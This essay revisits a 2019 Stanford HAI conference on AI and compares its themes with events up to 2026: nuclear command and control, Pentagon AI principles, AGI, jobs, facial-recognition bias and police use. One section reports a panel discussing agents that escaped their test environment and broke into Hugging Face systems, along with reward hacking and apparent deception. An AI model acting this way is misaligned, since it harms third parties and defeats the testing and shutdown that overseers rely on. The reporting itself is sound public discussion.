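Kahl also worried that someone might use AI-enabled cyberweapons against nuclear command and control, the people and networks that detect an attack and carry out orders to respond. Even an intrusion that did no damage could be dangerous, because a government that finds an intruder in its warning system may not be able to tell spying from preparation for a first strike. If it fears losing the ability to retaliate, it has a reason to launch early. This danger would remain even if the United States and China were equally powerful, and a third party could cause it.

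Zegart was more hopeful about what AI could do for intelligence work. Analysts had to sift through data that was growing ever faster, and machine learning could take over some of the mental effort. She thought the main obstacle was organisational, because bureaucracies are slow to adopt technology that changes how they work. Some of that slowness may be useful, though, because an agency that rushes to adopt an unreliable tool can miss a real threat or report one that doesn't exist.

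Schmidt oversaw two federal bodies, the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI. On 31 October, two days after the conference ended, the board approved principles for the Pentagon's ethical use of AI. The Pentagon adopted a revised version in February 2020. One principle requires that the military be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

### AGI and AI safety in 2019

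Schmidt brought up AGI in connection with deterrence, the effort to prevent attacks by threatening a response. He wondered how secretaries of state might share information once such systems existed. "What are the norms of this?" he asked, according to VentureBeat. He thought this would become very important as general intelligence became more possible "some time from now", and said countries had no "common regime" for it. In that account, he described a problem of diplomacy between governments and did not discuss whether a developer could keep control of the system.

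Parker's article opens with a much bolder claim, that experts at the event called the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence one of the biggest events in human history. But the article never names those experts or returns to the subject, so it is poor evidence of what speakers discussed.

In their proposal, Li and Etchemendy wrote that there was "plenty to be concerned about", but that "the Terminator isn't one of them". They considered stories about self-aware killer robots a distraction from lost jobs, biased decisions, propaganda and threats to privacy, all of which were real problems in 2019. They left out the possibility that an AI system could escape its developers' control without being self-aware or wanting to kill anyone.

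Schmidt's technical forecasts help explain why AGI seemed distant. Avelar noted that he regarded image and audio recognition as solved and said researchers had moved on to understanding whole scenes and learning from little data. VentureBeat reported that he expected major scientific advances from combining reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) with generative adversarial networks (in which two programs improve by competing). Neither account lists large language models among the advances. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, eight days after he spoke.

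The conference held a breakout session called "AI Safety", but no written account names its speakers or describes what they said. Stanford HAI listed several participants who worked on the reliability of machines, without assigning them to sessions. They included the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh, Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Mykel Kochenderfer and Marco Pavone, who taught aeronautics at Stanford.

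Kochenderfer used ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions, as a case study in a talk announced by Bay Area Science (2019). Its designers had to make it catch real dangers without giving so many false alarms that pilots might start to ignore it. They used computer optimisation to find rules that accounted for uncertainty, and ACAS X reduced both the risk of collision and the number of alerts.

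HAI also chose Kochenderfer to speak at a January 2020 event on "AI and Safety", which Stanford HAI's *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception* (2020) lists under the topic "Automation". This makes it likely that the October session was about dependable machines. But HAI's list also included Peter Cihon of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and Jessica Cussins Newman of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Either could have taken the discussion in another direction.

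### China and AI control in 2026

Kratsios, now director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has become less confident about America's position. In July 2026 he told Congress that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", according to Prokerala's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). He was promoting the Genesis Mission, through which more than 15 federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to scientific research with AI. Li and Etchemendy had wanted the government to spend more than twice that every year.

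He has also changed his mind about the research system, or at least his emphasis. At Stanford he said that federally funded university research, followed by commercial development, was "able to generate results". In an October 2026 interview he argued that science was slowing down and that private companies should play a bigger part. Donovan (2026) recounts the interview in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, but disagrees with him and calls the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak.

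US policy still aims to stay ahead of China, now with more emphasis on keeping China from getting American technology. The government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) warns that potential adversaries are trying to steal American intellectual property and data, and calls for removing excessive regulation. In *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Moriarty (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. Sacks was arguing against overregulation, so his estimate isn't neutral.

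HAI's discussions have changed more than US policy has. In September 2026, Rob Reich, who co-hosted the 2019 conference, joined the physicist Surya Ganguli and the computer scientist Diyi Yang for a public discussion of whether humans could lose control of AI. They began with a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

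Yang said that researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the intended task. The new element was that hundreds of agents had worked together over a long period. Ganguli warned that groups of models could behave in ways that no single model does, and that the science of such groups was only beginning. Reich was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception. "I think we have genuine cause for concern," he said, according to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*

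Engineers can test a collision-warning system like ACAS X in thousands of simulated encounters and trust the results, because it does not try to deceive them. Tests are less reliable when an agent hides its actions. The Pentagon's principle about deactivation is also harder to apply to such an agent, since operators must first notice that something is wrong. The panel's suggestions included independent testing, more transparency and public oversight, which were close to what Schaake had asked for in 2019.

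The panellists also thought that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made it hard to slow AI development. Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a coordinated slowdown so that people could better understand the risks. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. If China refuses to take part and Sacks's estimate is right, American companies could pause for less than a year before losing their lead.

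## Whom would AI help, and whom would it harm?

The economists at the conference expected AI to make society richer overall, but not to make everyone richer. Joy Buolamwini and the speakers on facial recognition were more worried about people whom AI systems misclassified or monitored.

### Who would gain from automation?

Erik Brynjolfsson told the first session that there was "no economic law" that everyone would benefit from new technology. The Stanford Daily reported that he pointed to stagnant median incomes, growing wealth inequality and jobs lost to computers. According to Avelar, he also cited a fall in life expectancy among poorer people, the first in a long while.

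Technology lets an economy produce more with the same amount of work, but the extra income may go mainly to people who own the machines or whose skills the machines make more valuable. People whose skills compete with the machines can end up with less income even if the country's total income grows.

Brynjolfsson had made the argument at greater length a month earlier in his testimony to Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019). He saw no danger of mass unemployment soon, because a typical job consists of 20 to 30 tasks and machine learning could do only some of them. A radiologist's job, for example, had 26 tasks. Software was getting good at reading scans but was little use for most of the others, such as advising patients. He expected people to outperform machines at most tasks "for decades".

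His proposals to Congress included teaching more creativity and teamwork, and taxing capital and labour at similar rates. If a government taxes wages more heavily than machines, a company can save money by automating a job even when the machine is no cheaper than the worker before tax.

Susan Athey wanted AI to expand what people could do at work instead of replacing them, Parker reported. According to Avelar, she thought full autonomy was difficult and that AI might mostly assist people in the near future. But she warned that designing a system to work with people was quite different from designing one to decide alone. A company that wants AI to assist its staff therefore has to plan for that from the start.

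For Athey, the "disaster we want to avoid" was too much market power anywhere in the supply chain, whether among robot makers or online platforms. She said it could bring "low wages or less employment but higher prices". If robots halved the cost of delivering groceries, competing companies would have to pass on much of the saving, so a driver who lost work would at least pay less for food. A company that controlled the robots or the platform could keep the saving, and could raise prices once its rivals had gone.

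She also said that a shorter commute was equivalent to a pay rise for many Americans, and that better transport would let people live where housing was cheaper. She thought AI could reduce inequality by making medical care and education more affordable.

The Stanford Daily misreported a number from the session when it wrote that $713 billion of economic activity was "projected to be lost" to machine learning. Brynjolfsson's slides for a workshop in May 2020, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* (2020), show that the figure is a total of US wages paid for certain work activities. Reviewers scored about 2,000 activities for how well they suited machine learning, and Brynjolfsson added up the wages for those in the top tenth that were also easy to measure.

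The $713 billion is therefore the total wages for work that machine learning might affect, not a forecast or an estimate of how much of that work machines would take over. *What Can Machines Learn* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018), the study behind the scores, found that machine learning could fully automate few occupations.

### What has happened to jobs

The best evidence on Brynjolfsson's argument comes from a paper he co-wrote. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers and found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

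The 19% figure compares two groups, so it does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of those jobs. Part of the gap could come from faster hiring in less exposed occupations. However, *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine"* (2026), the authors' summary, reports that the gap has continued to widen.

It is harder to show that AI caused the gap, because nobody randomly assigned employers to use it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), an earlier version of the study, tested other explanations. The pattern remained after accounting for shocks to individual firms, such as one company's bad year. It also remained when the analysis excluded technology firms or jobs that people can do remotely.

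Critics suggested that higher interest rates had caused employers to stop hiring. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, replied that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. Something else that mainly affected young workers in these occupations could still be responsible. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues called their 2025 results "consistent with" an effect of AI, which is weaker than saying that AI caused them.

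*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), by contrast, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers. It used a government household survey from June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the study still found no significant increase.

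Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find a job as a programmer and works in a shop instead is missing from the payroll count of young programmers but is not unemployed. That graduate may still have lost a good deal of income and experience.

So far, Brynjolfsson was right that mass unemployment was not close, but less accurate about who would be affected first. He had told Congress that AI would disproportionately affect the tasks of lower-wage workers, yet software engineering, one of the most exposed occupations, is well paid. His "for decades" timeline also looks too cautious. On SWE-bench, a programming test, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% a year later.

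Athey's distinction between assisting people and replacing them has held up well. In the 2025 version of the payroll study, the employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automated work instead of assisting workers. These studies did not measure prices or competition, so they do not test her warning about market power. Employment changed more than pay did, so the evidence fits the "less employment" part of her warning better than the "low wages" part.

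### How an average hides errors

Buolamwini opened her talk, "The Coded Gaze", with "AI, Ain't I a woman?", a reference to a speech associated with the abolitionist Sojourner Truth. She showed a video in which software misidentified the gender of famous Black women, including Michelle Obama and the journalist Ida B. Wells. According to Stanford HAI's *The Importance of Being 'Seen' By AI* (2019), she also described a program that could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She used the term "coded gaze" for the way such systems reflect the priorities and prejudices of the people with the power to build them.

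The research behind the talk tested facial analysis, specifically software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The Stanford Daily listed Google among the companies, but Google had no public gender classifier to test. The results were:

| Company | Overall accuracy | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, darker-skinned men | Error, lighter-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
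|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software was 93.7% accurate overall, but darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the people in the test, accounted for about 70% of its errors. For every 1,000 faces, it got about 63 wrong, including 44 of the roughly 213 that belonged to darker-skinned women. The other errors were on about 15 darker-skinned men and four lighter-skinned women, with none on lighter-skinned men.

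The average also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government collection of faces designed to be geographically diverse, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's software had kept the same error rate for each group, it would have scored about 98% on this collection while still misclassifying one in five darker-skinned women.

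Separating the results by skin colour or gender alone would not have shown how high the error rate was for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini called looking at one trait at a time "single-axis" analysis and argued for testing combinations of traits.

To do so, she and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for members with darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for members with lighter skin. All six countries ranked highly for women's representation in parliament. A dermatologist assigned the final skin labels using a six-point medical scale.

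The European pictures tended to be sharper, which might have explained the results. The researchers therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had consistent, good-quality photographs of people with a wide range of skin tones. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, which makes photo quality an unlikely explanation. The researchers noted that face shape or styles of presenting gender might matter as well as skin colour. The official portraits showed people facing the camera in good light, so errors were probably more common in everyday pictures.

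### Did publishing the results help?

The three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found in an August 2018 retest that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

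The Stanford Daily credited the new benchmark with improving the software, but a test set only measures performance. The companies had to change their products, and being publicly named is a plausible reason they did. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 to see whether they were improving too. Some of the gain may also have come from tuning the software to a known test set, the concern raised at the AI Index workshop.

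Buolamwini thought the problem extended beyond facial analysis. Her *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) to the House science committee describes an experimental hiring tool at Amazon that learned from ten years of hiring data and ranked applicants lower if their CVs contained the word "women's". At the conference, Reid Hoffman warned that AI could lock in racial bias on a large scale and in ways that people might not be able to trace. A popular hiring program can reject similar applicants at hundreds of companies, while a prejudiced manager can do so only at one.

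She also described what she called "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort that people spend when a system was designed for somebody else. Error rates can miss this harm. One transgender Uber driver reported more than 100 requests to verify their identity over 18 months, and had to pull over and take a photograph each time. Even if the driver had passed every check, they would have lost working time that other drivers did not.

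### A tax and a pledge

Buolamwini proposed an "algorithmic accountability tax", under which companies would pay a small percentage of their research and development budgets into a separate fund for public-interest research that monitors commercial AI. Researchers could then study companies without asking them for grants, which would address Jack Poulson's worry about scholars who depend on the industry. But a tax on research budgets would charge the companies that develop AI and take little from an employer or police force that buys a finished product and uses it badly.

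The tax does not appear to have become law in the United States. In June 2020 Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, instead called on major technology companies to commit $1 million to groups such as Data for Black Lives and Black in AI, VentureBeat reported. Donations can help such groups, but a company can stop giving if it dislikes their findings.

Her other remedy was the Safe Face Pledge, which the Algorithmic Justice League and a privacy centre at Georgetown Law had launched in December 2018. Companies that signed promised not to let anyone use their facial analysis technology for killing people or for lawless policing, and to be open about government use. The pledge's website lists three launch signatories, none of them a technology giant: a social enterprise working in Africa and South Asia, a British identity company and a facial analysis firm. The organisers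 closed the project in February 2021.

The large companies had meanwhile come under pressure from nationwide protests against police violence. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted or ended police use of their facial recognition products, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). Amazon paused police use for one year and later extended the pause indefinitely. These changes achieved part of what the pledge had asked for.

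These decisions had the same limits as LinkedIn's refusal to sell its data. Ryan Calo, a law professor, had warned in Stanford CIS's *Privacy groups urge tech firms to sign Safe Face Pledge* that if some companies refused to sell the software, others would sell it. "We cannot rely on self-regulation," Buolamwini told VentureBeat after Amazon announced its pause.

### Cameras on police officers

Matt Cagle, the civil-liberties lawyer who helped draft San Francisco's ban, spoke on the panel "Race, Rights and Facial Recognition". He warned that combining cheap, ready-made facial recognition with public databases and police body cameras could put "more eyes watching us as we go down the street", and that the risk would grow as the equipment became cheaper. He also warned that inaccurate systems would lead to false arrests and wrongful deaths.

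Better software would reduce the second danger, though perhaps less than people expect. If cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are wanted, software that finds all ten but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000 will flag about 100 innocent people. Roughly 91% of its alerts will then be wrong. Stanford HAI reported that 91% of the matches from a system in South Wales were wrong, and that the system had captured and stored the biometric data of 2,451 innocent people without their knowledge.

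Greater accuracy doesn't reduce the first danger and can make it worse. A system that recognises everyone correctly can record who attended a protest or visited a clinic, and people can't change their faces as they can a password. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), submitted to the House oversight committee, cites a report that IBM had given New York police tools for searching video by skin tone. Labelling skin colour more accurately would make such a tool better at racial profiling. Buolamwini asked Congress to halt further police adoption of facial recognition until proper rules were in place.

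Three weeks before the conference, California enacted a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, which expired at the start of 2023. Cagle continued to press for wider limits, and in June 2020 Fortune (2020) quoted him urging Congress and state legislatures to stop police use of the technology.

Later tests also found unequal errors in software that identifies people, which *Gender Shades* had not examined. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published results for 189 algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or African American people than two white people. The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller differences between groups, which is good evidence that developers can reduce this kind of bias.

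But officers who trust the software too much can turn its errors into wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would not arrest people based on facial recognition results alone. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after false matches, and that some police forces had skipped basic checks, such as looking for an alibi. With more accurate software, those checks are necessary less often, but officers may also be tempted to stop making them.

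In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the combination that Cagle described, with body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The cameras came from Axon, a leading supplier to American police, which had decided in 2019 not to put facial recognition on its body cameras.

### Small data and human work

Stephanie Dinkins, HAI's artist in residence, wanted communities to make their own AI. Her sculpture *Not the Only One* answers visitors' questions aloud, drawing on the lives of three generations of Black women in her family. She built its dataset from interviews with relatives and from books, television shows and radio programmes that the family knew. According to The Stanford Daily, she asked how oral history and "small data" could challenge the dominance of big data, and said she didn't believe "that the math will take care of" the narrow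 range of perspectives in the technology industry.

A company can collect more pictures of Black women to balance its dataset and improve its software without giving them any say in what it does with the pictures. Dinkins's approach solves this problem, since her family knew the purpose of the material they supplied. But the method suits a family memoir better than a medical test. A diagnostic system needs examples from many kinds of patients, which a few dozen interviews can't provide.

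Ge Wang, who designs musical instruments and teaches at Stanford, offered two principles from his book *Artful Design*: people should automate anything they can, but "that which cannot be meaningfully automated should not be". He wanted designers to consider each use of AI separately and balance automation with human contact.

Brynjolfsson's example of the radiologist is a useful test of Wang's principles. Software can read a scan, but a patient with cancer may want a doctor to explain the result, even if a machine could deliver the same words. Under these principles, a hospital could automate reading the scan and leave explaining the result to people. But the principles don't specify who decides what is meaningful, and a hospital trying to cut costs may disagree with its patients.
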